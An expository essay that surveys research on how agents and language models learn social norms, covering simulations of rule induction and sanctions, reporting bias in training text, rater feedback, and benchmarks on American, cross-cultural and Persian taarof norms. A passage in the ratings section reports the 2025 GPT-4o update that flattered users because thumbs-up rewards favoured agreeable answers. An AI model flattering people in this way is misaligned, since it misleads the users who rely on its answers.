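Tan later worked on software that has to find the rules itself. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, placed simulated characters, or agents, in a small world with apple orchards and a river. The agents get points for eating apples, which grow back faster where other apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms. One forbids them to take apples from another agent's territory, and another requires an agent in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

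In this simulated world, agents never punish one another, and a newcomer watches everything the others do. It has a list of 68 candidate rules, which Oldenburg and Tan generated by combining conditions and thresholds. For each rule, the newcomer works out what the other agents would probably do if they were trying to collect apples while obeying that rule, and compares this with what they did. If an agent walks past a ripe apple in its neighbour's territory, the rule against taking it becomes more probable, because an agent trying to collect apples would otherwise probably have taken it.

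The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned by trial and error had needed millions. But it also accepted many rules that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, and only 32% of the rules it accepted were real (roughly four real norms and nine false ones). The share of accepted rules that were real fell with more observation. It was 47% a quarter of the way through, though the newcomer had found fewer of the real norms by then.

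Oldenburg and Tan traced some of the imaginary norms to situations that never occurred. For instance, the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. No agent had moved under those conditions because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. A human outsider could similarly conclude that a family forbids arguing at dinner when the family just has nothing to argue about.

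Other imaginary norms came from a mathematical shortcut. A full Bayesian calculation would compare every possible combination of the 68 rules, which would take far too long, so the program evaluated each rule as if it were the only one. As a result, it can't take into account that another rule already explains the observations. If the agents have a duty to clean the river at 30% pollution, a separate rule about 40% adds nothing, but the program can infer both.

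The newcomer also missed a real obligation. A farmer was supposed to pay its cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner to do so. Because the farmer often failed, the newcomer still gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. Anyone who judged by conduct alone could make the same mistake about the Alpine villagers, who thought one son should inherit the farm but divided it anyway.

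In this world, prohibitions were easier to pass on than obligations. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with ignorant new ones, the rule against eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because an agent could learn the duties of its role from only one other agent. The program has an advantage over a human outsider in learning prohibitions, because its model includes the fact that everyone wants apples.

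Finally, Oldenburg and Tan put three newcomers together with no experienced agents. Each assumed that the others knew the norms, tried out possible rules and watched what the others did. They settled on norms, many of which served no purpose. Similarly, two guests who each wait for the other to start eating could both conclude that the house has a rule against starting first.

### Learning from public sanctions

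A different approach is to learn from punishment alone. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a classifier that predicts, from a picture of another agent, whether the group would punish that agent. Agents punish one another by firing a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps. The classifier treats firing as disapproval and passing up a chance to fire as approval.

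Every agent learns from every such event in the group, including those it wasn't present for. Agents also receive a bonus for punishing when their classifier predicts punishment and a penalty for punishing when it doesn't, which motivates them to punish what the group already punishes.

In one of the games, agents plant red, green or blue berries. A colour grows better the more common it is, so everyone would gain if they all planted the same one, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Agents take on the colour they last planted, so others can see what they have been doing. With the classifier, groups were better at settling on a single colour, and earned more in total even after subtracting the reward lost through punishments. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers, because a few agents happened to plant it early on and the others began to punish agents who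 planted other colours.

The groups did less well when each agent could learn only from sanctions it had seen itself, but still did better than groups without the classifier. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it continue learning in the second game, the agents' total reward rose quickly and then collapsed. One possible reason is that once punishment stops agents from doing something, the classifier sees no new examples of it being punished and stops classifying it as forbidden. An observer of the Ju/'hoansi who listened only for complaints would have the same difficulty.

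The least realistic part of the design is that it counts every missed chance to punish as approval. This would imply that everyone in Kima'i's village approved of his affair until his rival denounced it. In the visitor's calculation, silence lowers the probability of a norm from 0.40 to 0.29. Treating that silence as approval would assume that the family almost always speaks up when someone breaks a norm.

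### How pointless rules can help

Many human norms have no obvious benefit, such as wearing certain colours to funerals or using only one hand for certain tasks. Some computer scientists call these "silly rules", and enforcement may explain why they are common. To study this, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) added a pointless taboo to a simulated society in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*.

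Their agents gather 24 kinds of berry, one of which is poisonous. An agent that eats the poisonous kind notices nothing for 100 steps, and then gets only one point for each berry instead of four. By that time it has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to tell which one was to blame. Köster and colleagues compared three societies:

- The first has no rules.
- The second has a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others, and any agent that then punishes it earns a net 15 points. Punishing an innocent agent costs the punisher 20.
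- The third has the same taboo and another on a harmless berry, enforced in the same way.

Agents in the society without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Those with one taboo did better, and those with two did best. Late in training, agents with two forbidden berries ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one. They were also less likely to relapse into punishing the innocent. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice the second taboo gave the agents. They had more offenders to punish and more punishments to learn from, and the skill of punishing offenders is the same whether or not the berry is poisonous.

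The benefit to the group was smaller. Punishing someone for eating a harmless berry wastes effort, and the society with two taboos earned clearly more only for a stretch in the middle of training. The simulation also doesn't explain where norms come from, since Köster and colleagues wrote the taboos into the environment. The agents didn't have to infer what was forbidden from ambiguous reactions, because every offender changed colour.

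An earlier simulation by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-workers, which Köster and colleagues cite, suggests that silly rules can also show whether a group enforces its rules at all. Suppose the visitor notices that the family reproaches people for putting their elbows on the table about 80% of the time. If they treat eating early the same way, he can replace his guess of 0.4 with 0.8. Silence after the cousin's early start would then lower the probability of the norm to 0.12 instead of 0.29.

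Arbitrary rules also show why an observer shouldn't judge whether something is a norm by whether it makes sense. Köster and colleagues mention people in Latin America who add ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most can say only that it is their tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a serious disease. An outsider who looked for a purpose might dismiss this rule. They could just as easily invent a deep reason for a rule that has none, as Griaule may have done with Dogon houses.

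### Where the candidate rules come from

All of these programs start with much of the answer. Tan and Ong supplied one norm, Oldenburg and Tan supplied 68, and Köster and colleagues' environment labelled every offender. Vinitsky and colleagues supplied no list, but their classifier classifies behaviour from a single image, so it can learn only norms whose breach is visible in one image.

The visitor has the same problem on a smaller scale, because he considered only one norm, "the eldest eats first". Suppose he had divided its prior probability equally between that norm and "nobody eats until everyone is seated", and that both fit what he saw equally well. After the reproach, he would still be 93% sure that there was some norm, but would give each version only 47%. If the true rule isn't on his list, its share of the probability goes to whichever wrong rule fits best, and he can't detect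 the mistake from the result.

A program that only weighs the rules it starts with can't add new ones, as fieldworkers can when, for example, an informant's answer suggests an explanation they hadn't thought of.

Newer systems use language models to propose the candidates. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write many short programs that could explain a person's behaviour. Bayesian inference then gives more weight to programs that predict each action correctly, and to shorter ones. In one example, a household robot picks up a toy. It could be tidying the bedroom or putting toys on the living-room chairs, and the system continues to consider both programs until the robot puts the toy on a chair. The method was up to 50% more accurate than the methods it was compared with, and predicted people's actions in a simple game as well as other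 people did. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a language model supplies the parts of an explanation and a fixed probabilistic model uses them to make inferences.

This removes the need for a list written in advance, but Jha and colleagues infer a script, which is a kind of regularity. The program "Wait until the grandmother has taken a mouthful, then eat" would predict the grandson's behaviour very well, whether he was following a norm or only a habit. To find norms, the system would also need programs for what people do when someone departs from the script.

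### Whether sanctions are visible and deserved

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents know about every sanction in the group and always recognise a sanction when it happens. This is somewhat realistic, because people do learn from sanctions they haven't seen. Vinitsky and colleagues compare their public record of sanctions to gossip, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) also treats a sanction as information for everyone who hears of it. For example, someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately has no effect on the prime minister, but the friend learns how people expect a prime minister to behave. An outsider, however, may hear the gossip later than everyone else, or may be the person it is about.

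The visitor can allow for this by changing his numbers. Suppose the family reproaches people mostly in private, so that he would see only one reproach for every ten breaches. Silence then lowers the probability of a norm only from 0.40 to 0.38. Suppose instead that he would see 40% of reproaches, but the family is bad-tempered and snaps at people 20% of the time for no good reason. A reproach then raises the probability only to 0.58.

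Changing the numbers doesn't help when what looks like a sanction isn't one. The Ju/'hoansi insult a successful hunter's meat whether or not he has done anything wrong. A classifier trained on their insults would learn that bringing home a large animal is forbidden. Vinitsky and colleagues recognise this ambiguity. Drivers, for example, sound their horns to warn of danger as well as to rebuke one another. Agents in the researchers' own study sometimes fired at others just to get more berries, but the classifier still recorded every shot as disapproval.

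Real sanctions also tend not to specify the offence. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often respond to a breach with silence, avoidance or exclusion. Jean Briggs, for example, learned what she had done wrong only from a letter.

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) model punishment as a choice by someone who may care about justice, dislike the offender or stand to gain. An observer has to infer both how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher. If an aunt scolds the cousin for eating early, the visitor might conclude that the cousin broke a norm, or that the aunt dislikes him.

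To test the model, Radkani and colleagues made up societies in which, for example, an authority catches someone "daxing" and may take away some of his possessions. In the first study, 358 people rated how wrong such acts were on a seven-point scale. When they knew nothing about the act but believed the authority cared about justice, they rated it about 1.3 points more wrong if he punished it than if he let it pass. The difference was about 0.6 points smaller if the authority did not particularly care about justice. In another study, people learned more about an act from punishment by the offender's ally than by his competitor, since an ally would normally prefer to let him off.

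This explains why people can watch the same punishments and still disagree about the norm. Radkani and colleagues told one group that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless. Both groups then saw the authority punish it harshly four days in a row. Afterwards the groups were still two points apart on how wrong daxing was, and they now also disagreed about whether the authority was just. Both groups were reasoning sensibly, since those who thought daxing harmless had good reason to doubt anyone who punished it so severely.

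The dinner visitor could use the model to discount the aunt's scolding if he knows how she gets on with the cousin. Radkani and colleagues' participants had an easier task, because the story told them who was punishing whom and for what. More recent work has not generally dropped the older assumptions either. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 50 arbitrary norms, such as rules about how to queue or which door to leave by. A red cross immediately appears over any agent that breaks the norm, and everyone can see it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is less clear. When researchers use the test to study language models, it will measure only how well the models learn under these favourable conditions.

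### One norm for everybody

Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer assumes that all the other agents know and share the norms. It therefore doesn't have to estimate what each agent believes, and it can treat evidence about one agent as evidence about the rest. The assumption allows different duties for different people, as long as the list contains rules such as "cleaners must clean the river", but it rules out disagreement about the norms and ignorance of them.

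Real families include people who are exempt from a rule and people who follow different rules. If the person who eats early is a four-year-old whom the family exempts, his early start and their silence are not evidence about what adults may do. The visitor should leave the probability of the norm at 0.49, but the calculation would reduce it to 0.29. A daughter-in-law who follows her own parents' rules would cause a similar error. The consensus model at least gives a warning when informants fall into two large groups. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which surveys methods of identifying norms, still lists as research questions how to distinguish one individual's norms from society's and whether a program can detect sub-communities.

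A group may also not have settled on a norm yet. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026) studied this with a game about a car park. Two players each choose one of six spaces at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. They pay heavily if they pick the same space, and get a discount if they pick different spaces of the same colour. Colours and prices change every round, so the players need a general rule.

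In the first experiment, 58 pairs could discuss their plans. Yu and Thompson gave a language model each pair's messages and choices, and the model wrote programs to represent the rule the pair was following. The best programs matched 66% of the pairs' later choices, compared with 56% for programs that trained people had written for some of the pairs. These rules were easier to find than most unwritten norms because the players had put them into words.

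Yu and Thompson then taught three of the rules to 1,348 new people. Under one rule, for example, one player takes the cheapest space in a colour that appears at least twice, the other takes the second cheapest, and they swap roles each round. Some players met a partner who had learned the same rule, and others met one who had learned a different one. When partners knew different rules and couldn't discuss them during the game, they often stopped using the rules they had learned or fell back on simpler ones. Some stopped taking turns, so that one player always got the cheaper space. When Yu and Thompson let partners talk once, halfway through, the more complex rules survived much better.

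An algorithm that assumes a single shared norm would classify the mismatched pairs as following one rule carelessly, when each player was carefully following a different rule. If its observations began later, it might correctly identify the simpler rule but could not detect that neither player had arrived with it. A visitor who joins the family soon after a wedding could be in the same position. The bride may be used to eating as soon as she has food on her plate, and the order of eating may depend on whether anyone has talked to her about it.

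## What language models learn about norms from text and ratings

A language model learns about norms from text that people wrote for one another, from people's ratings of its answers, and from documents in which its developers describe how it should behave. It has no experience of taking part in situations where norms apply, such as a dinner where each person waits for someone else to start. Fieldworkers use evidence similar to all three of the model's sources, and they know some of the ways it can mislead.

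### Text written by insiders

People wrote most of a model's training text for other people, not in answer to a researcher's questions. This avoids some problems of interviews, such as leading questions and answers shaped by courtesy to a visiting stranger. The text also contains things that a researcher lodging with a family seldom hears, such as rules ("In our house the eldest eats first"), apologies ("Sorry, I started without you") and gossip ("He was halfway through his rice before Grandma sat down").

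A model can predict the next word without separating norms from regularities. It can learn the difference only as far as writers mark it, for instance by apologising for some departures from routine and not for others. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) treats models as aggregators of human opinion. It assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely a model is to accept it. If so, people who write more have more influence on the model, and a claim copied across a thousand websites can count as a thousand opinions.

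Training text also mixes outsiders' accounts of a community with the community's own. A model trained on text about the Dogon will encounter many retellings of Griaule's story of the invisible star, few of them by Dogon. Van Beek could ask villagers where they had heard the story, which a model can't do during training.

### What people leave out

Writers also leave out what their readers already know. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen or are true and how often people write them down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". "Green banana" is also more common than "yellow banana", because a banana's colour is worth mentioning when it isn't yellow.

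In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Maurice Bloch, who worked among the Zafimaniry of Madagascar, argued that the ideas people most rely on often go without saying. People acquire these ideas by living and working alongside others, and what they tell an anthropologist may be an explanation they have put together for the occasion. Bloch's remedy was long participation in daily life. A model trained on text doesn't have that experience, and people may not write down what is obvious to everyone in their community.

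Reporting bias hides some norms more than others, and a norm that nobody breaks would leave almost no trace in writing. Suppose families with an eldest-first rule eat 1,000 dinners, and someone starts early at ten of them. People write about half of the early starts, but only about one in 1,000 of the ordinary dinners. The written record then contains five early starts and about one dinner where everybody waited. A reader who took these accounts as a fair sample would conclude that people break the rule at five dinners out of six. The same reader might still correctly infer that the rule exists, because the five accounts probably mention that somebody was annoyed.

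If people write more about outrage than about letting things pass, models should expect too much punishment. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern. They took 450 descriptions of misbehaviour originally from Reddit, such as wearing a friend's underwear, and asked 871 people in the United States how the offender's family and friends, acquaintances and strangers would and should react. They asked six models the same questions.

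People expected restraint from anyone who didn't know the offender well. They expected strangers to do nothing in about 60% of cases, compared with 22% for close friends and family. The models predicted more gossip and more confrontation than people did. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip towards telling the offender off, while people still preferred restraint. The models also matched people's answers better on what observers would do than on what they should do, which suggests that the models had learned more about regularities than about norms.

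Rai and colleagues suggest that the training text may over-represent moral outrage and that later training may reward decisive condemnation, but their study can't separate these causes. The human answers were also predictions, and people tend to overestimate how readily others punish, so the models may be even further from what bystanders actually do than the comparison implies.

More text would not necessarily help, because people leave out the same things however much they write. Kamath and colleagues tested this on models that learn from pictures and their captions. Someone who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say it shows 37 people standing behind a field. In one collection of about two billion captions, only an estimated 0.1% described where one object was in relation to another. Models trained on such captions were bad at judging position and number,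 and neither larger models nor more captions, including captions translated from other languages, solved the problem. Changing the annotators' instructions did help. For the same pictures, some instructions produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as others.

Kamath and colleagues' results may apply less strongly to norms, which they did not study, because people have more reason to write about a rude guest than about the number of spectators behind a field. But the results suggest that developers who want a model to learn what people usually leave unstated will have to ask people to state it, which a linguist would call elicitation.

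### Ratings as a kind of judgment

After training a language model on text, developers usually collect ratings. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any answer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

A rating resembles a felicity judgment. The rater only has to notice that one answer suits the situation better, so ratings can convey norms that raters could not put into words. Ratings also supply the negative evidence that ordinary text lacks, because the rater rejects an answer. But a linguist changes one detail at a time to find out what caused a rejection, whereas two answers from a model may differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else. A linguist can also ask what the informant had in mind.

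In Bicchieri's terms, raters asked "Which answer do you prefer?" give a personal opinion, whereas norms depend on what people expect of one another. A rater in one country may also be judging an apology meant for a reader in another. If two groups of raters follow different norms, the reward model may learn a compromise that suits neither, or the preference of whichever group supplied more ratings. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) objects more broadly to inferring values from behavioural signals and stated preferences, which she compares to describing a wink as a muscle contraction. By that standard, a click on the better answer is thin evidence, because it records the rater's choice but not how the rater interpreted the answer.

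Ratings can also turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. In the usual mathematical model, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but blunter one 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the agreeable answer's score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Developers normally balance this score against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best solution multiplies the original odds of giving the agreeable answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/0.1, or about 58. A model that originally gave each answer half the time would then give the agreeable one about 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the other.

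OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. The company explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the change had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, while some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

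The result looks like gratuitous concurrence but has a different cause. A model can learn to say yes because raters preferred answers in which it said yes.

### Written guidelines

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. They can use such a document to instruct human raters, or they can have a model choose between two answers according to a written principle and train on those choices.

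Fieldworkers sometimes receive something similar to a developer's document, such as a mission's rules or an elder's account of how people ought to live. They treat it as good evidence of what its author wants and weaker evidence of what everyone else expects. What a developer wants from its model may likewise differ from what people expect of one another, since a company can reasonably forbid its model to do things that people let their friends do.

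A general rule such as "be respectful" also doesn't specify which behaviour counts as respectful. Accepting a free ride from a taxi driver is respectful in some countries and rude in others. As with Geertz's winks, a model has to recognise the situation before it can apply the rule. It can learn to do so only from its other training, so a written principle doesn't fill the gaps in the training text. The principle can even hide them, because the model may confidently explain how its answer was respectful.

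### Appropriateness as pattern completion

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues propose that people follow norms much as language models complete text. In their theory, a person's brain contains something like a language model, which predicts what comes next and acts on the prediction. The person in effect asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and then, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

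In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most probable continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana instead. If the other object is a plate, she doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already built into the system that makes the prediction.

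The last two cases illustrate the theory's distinction between explicit and implicit norms. People can state an explicit norm, and it affects their behaviour when they call it to mind. An implicit norm has become part of the prediction system through long repetition, so people follow it without thinking and may be unable to state it. Leibo and colleagues compare explicit norms to information in a language model's current input, and implicit norms to information held in its internal numbers. They use this comparison to explain why further training changes a model's behaviour more reliably than an instruction typed into a conversation does.

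On this account, the hungry grandson waits because waiting is the most probable continuation for a grandson at that table, not because he has weighed his appetite against what his cousins will think. Waiting is a convention because it depends on the precedents in his memory. If he remembered his cousins starting early, he would be more likely to do so himself. Waiting becomes a norm when people also conventionally sanction those who start early. The theory mostly concerns conduct among strangers, so the sanctioning has to be conventional in the wider society, and a rule peculiar to one family wouldn't qualify.

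Bicchieri would say that the grandson prefers to wait, given his expectations. Leibo and colleagues reply that such theories have to assume people's preferences, while theirs explains how people acquire them. They also claim that theirs needs fewer assumptions. Their theory does explain tacit knowledge neatly, since a system that predicts well doesn't need to store its rules as sentences.

Leibo and colleagues generally treat a model trained on enough cultural text as a good stand-in for what adults in a society share. Bloch's point makes this part of the theory doubtful, because the grandson learned much of what he knows by sitting at the table, and if nobody wrote it down, a model has no precedent to complete. Leibo and colleagues can answer that the grandson's prediction system learned from his life and not from a corpus, so a model's failure would show only that text is a poor substitute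 for experience. But then researchers can't easily use language models to test the theory, since they would count successes as support for it and blame failures on the training data. They can therefore learn more about the text than about the theory from how well models predict norms.

### Predicting the average American

The text is very informative about American norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. There were also, by coincidence, 555 participants, all from the United States, and each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

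The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 participants came. Participants could give only whole numbers, but the model still beat 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers too. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each beat at least 96% of participants on the same test.

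However, the model predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose that half the country rates a behaviour 8 and the other half rates it 2. A model that answers 5 predicts the average perfectly, although nobody holds that view. Every participant is three points off, even if they all know exactly how divided the country is. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely estimating a shared standard. That is plausible for shouting in church, but less so where people disagree about what the standard should be.

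The same four researchers then gave people the model's task. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), 320 people estimated the American averages for the 555 scenarios, and six models clearly outperformed the average person. The difference in tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the models' advantage, though beating the average person is a weaker result than beating everyone. People often gave extreme answers, as if every behaviour were either right or wrong, even though the researchers had asked for an average.

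The models still misjudged some behaviors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it 6.4. Strimling and colleagues think that people pictured a congregation reading hymns or scripture, while the model interpreted it as someone reading a book alone. Claude and Gemini also rated it too low, though GPT-5 rated it too high. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because films and novels include so much of it and rarely show how it affects the person in the next seat. All four also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, possibly because the word usually sounds negative, even though mumbling may be the politest way to talk there.

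The four models often made mistakes in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. This limits what a researcher can gain by consulting several models. Averaging the answers of four equally good informants would halve the typical error if their errors were unrelated, but would reduce it by only about a fifth if the errors had a correlation of 0.49. The follow-up study found that pooling models' estimates helped little, while pooling people's estimates made them much more accurate because different people made different errors. Combining people's estimates with models' estimates worked best.

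The consensus model would give badly misleading results with such informants. Four language models that agree about reading in the classroom may be more like one informant answering four times than four relatives whom the visitor questions separately.

### Norms in ninety societies

A model could do well on American norms and still know little about how norms differ between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this with GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model estimated the average rating that people in each of 90 societies would give to 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The human ratings came from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people that Eriksson,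 Strimling and colleagues published in 2025.

A model can misjudge the size of the differences between societies or their pattern. Suppose that three societies rate a behaviour at −1, 0 and 1. Estimates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would rank the societies correctly but make them too similar, while estimates of 1, 0 and −1 would get the size of the differences right but reverse the order. Eriksson and colleagues measured size by comparing how widely the models' estimates and the survey's averages were spread across societies. They measured pattern by the correlation between the estimates and the averages, which would be 1 if a model's estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the survey's averages.

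| Model | Estimated differences as a share of measured differences | Average correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

In every model's answers, societies differed less than half as much as they actually did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Correcting for random error in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations between them to only 0.26 to 0.40.

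This is compatible with the American results, because much of what makes a behaviour appropriate is similar across societies, so a model can predict fairly well within each one by giving nearly the same ratings for all of them. Within any one society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so a reluctance to use the ends of the scale doesn't explain why their ratings differed so little between societies. Their ratings looked more like one society's norms with small adjustments for the others.

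When Eriksson and colleagues asked for ratings without naming a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But these ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers. Among the 90 societies surveyed, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in how closely its answers matched the models' ratings.

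The survey is an imperfect benchmark because it used convenience samples, and about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students. Models that accurately predicted the general population's ratings might therefore look wrong. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict university students' ratings and compared its answers with those of the student respondents. The correlation was 0.30, versus 0.28 when the question didn't mention students, so the high share of students explains very little of the model's error.

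### Why models know more about kissing than talking

The models were fairly good at identifying where people object to kissing and flirting in public, but could hardly identify where people object to talking or reading a newspaper. The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would consider its main problem. The more often people answered that it was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless, the better the models identified which societies disapproved. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed this pattern in GPT-5's answers, then registered it as a prediction and confirmed it in the other three models.

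Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people discuss cultural differences in vulgarity more explicitly, so the training text contains more about them. Travel guides warn couples not to kiss in the street, but few would mention how people feel about someone reading a newspaper at a party. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, but the explanation is hard to confirm with only 15 behaviours, and the researchers did not measure how often the training data mention each one. They also suggest that models may instead have learned more about ideas of purity, which are associated with concerns about vulgarity.

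If the knowledge exists in other languages, asking in those languages might bring it out. Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. Correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models differentiated more between societies, though still too little, and some of the extra differences were wrong. A language is also a rough guide to a community's norms when several communities share it. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire and given different ratings, but no model recovered the difference in either English or Arabic.

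### Refusals that may not mean no

Language made a larger difference in a study of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean an offer or a refusal literally. An Iranian taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time," but he expects the passenger to insist on paying, so it would be a mistake to thank him and get out. Someone who declines tea may be waiting for the host to offer again. A fieldworker who recorded only the first reply would misread many of these exchanges.

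For *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 role-play scenarios based on academic and cultural descriptions of taarof, and native speakers reviewed the scenarios. Most call for taarof. For example, when a boss who is getting up for coffee offers an employee some, the employee should decline at first. In the others, taarof would be out of place. If an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, refusing could be disrespectful. The researchers gave all the scenarios to five models and 30 of the scenarios to 33 people.

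| Who answered | Appropriate answers when taarof was expected | Appropriate answers when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five models, asked in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models scored much like non-Iranians and made some similar mistakes. When a host said, "I won't take no for an answer," one non-Iranian replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Both groups also explained their answers with stereotypes about men and women. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying, but explained that the man customarily pays. Taarof requires a friend of either sex to insist in that situation. Someone who checked only whether the model had refused the offer would have concluded that it knew the norm.

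Polite answers often failed to meet Iranian expectations. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of the answers from Meta's Llama 3 as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met those expectations. Most of the failures were courteous by other standards, such as warm thanks for a favour that the speaker should first have declined.

Asking in Persian raised the models' scores by 11 to 33 percentage points. DeepSeek V3, for example, went from 36.6% to 68.6%. This suggests that some models had learned more about taarof than they showed when answering in English. But Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian, did slightly worse than the original when asked in English, so training on Persian text was not enough by itself.

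*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for this. Taarof depends on understandings that people never write down, such as how many times to refuse and how that number changes with rank. Writers mostly mention taarof approvingly, and the six models in the study tended to approve of any scenario that mentioned it. They approved of a guest who refused twice and accepted the third offer, and also of a guest who accepted at once. A model can learn this tendency without ratings, from text in which a custom's name nearly always appears alongside positive words.

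The 2025 test is limited because all five models date from 2024, each human group had only 11 members, and the models gave a single reply, although real taarof goes back and forth. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that one politeness ritual is too narrow a measure of cultural knowledge. That objection is fair if the score is used as a general grade, but the narrow focus also makes the models' mistakes easier to see.

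Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3 taarof. Twelve worked examples, one for each kind of interaction, raised its score on scenarios that called for taarof from 37% to 58%. Further training on pairs of appropriate and inappropriate replies raised it to 79% on scenarios it had not seen, close to the native speakers' level. The training set had only 532 items, but Iranians who knew the norm had chosen what went into it, in effect making explicit what they would normally leave unsaid.

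Few communities will prepare such a set for every model that joins them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, predicts that models with memory and more information about their users will adapt better to a particular user's norms, but reports little evidence so far that they do.

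## Testing language models as newcomers to a group

A model that joins a group chat or software project usually has no training examples from that group, so it has to work out the local norms from what the members do. Four studies from 2026 tested whether models can do this. The researchers hid a norm in three of them and a grammar rule in the fourth, then checked whether the model could find it.

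A correct answer doesn't by itself show that a model has inferred a group's norm. Suppose the visitor to the family dinners grew up in a house where the eldest ate first. On his first evening he waits for the grandmother to eat, which is correct, but he has learned nothing about this family. If its rule were that the cook eats first, he would wait for the grandmother just as confidently and be wrong.

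### Recognising a language instead of analysing it

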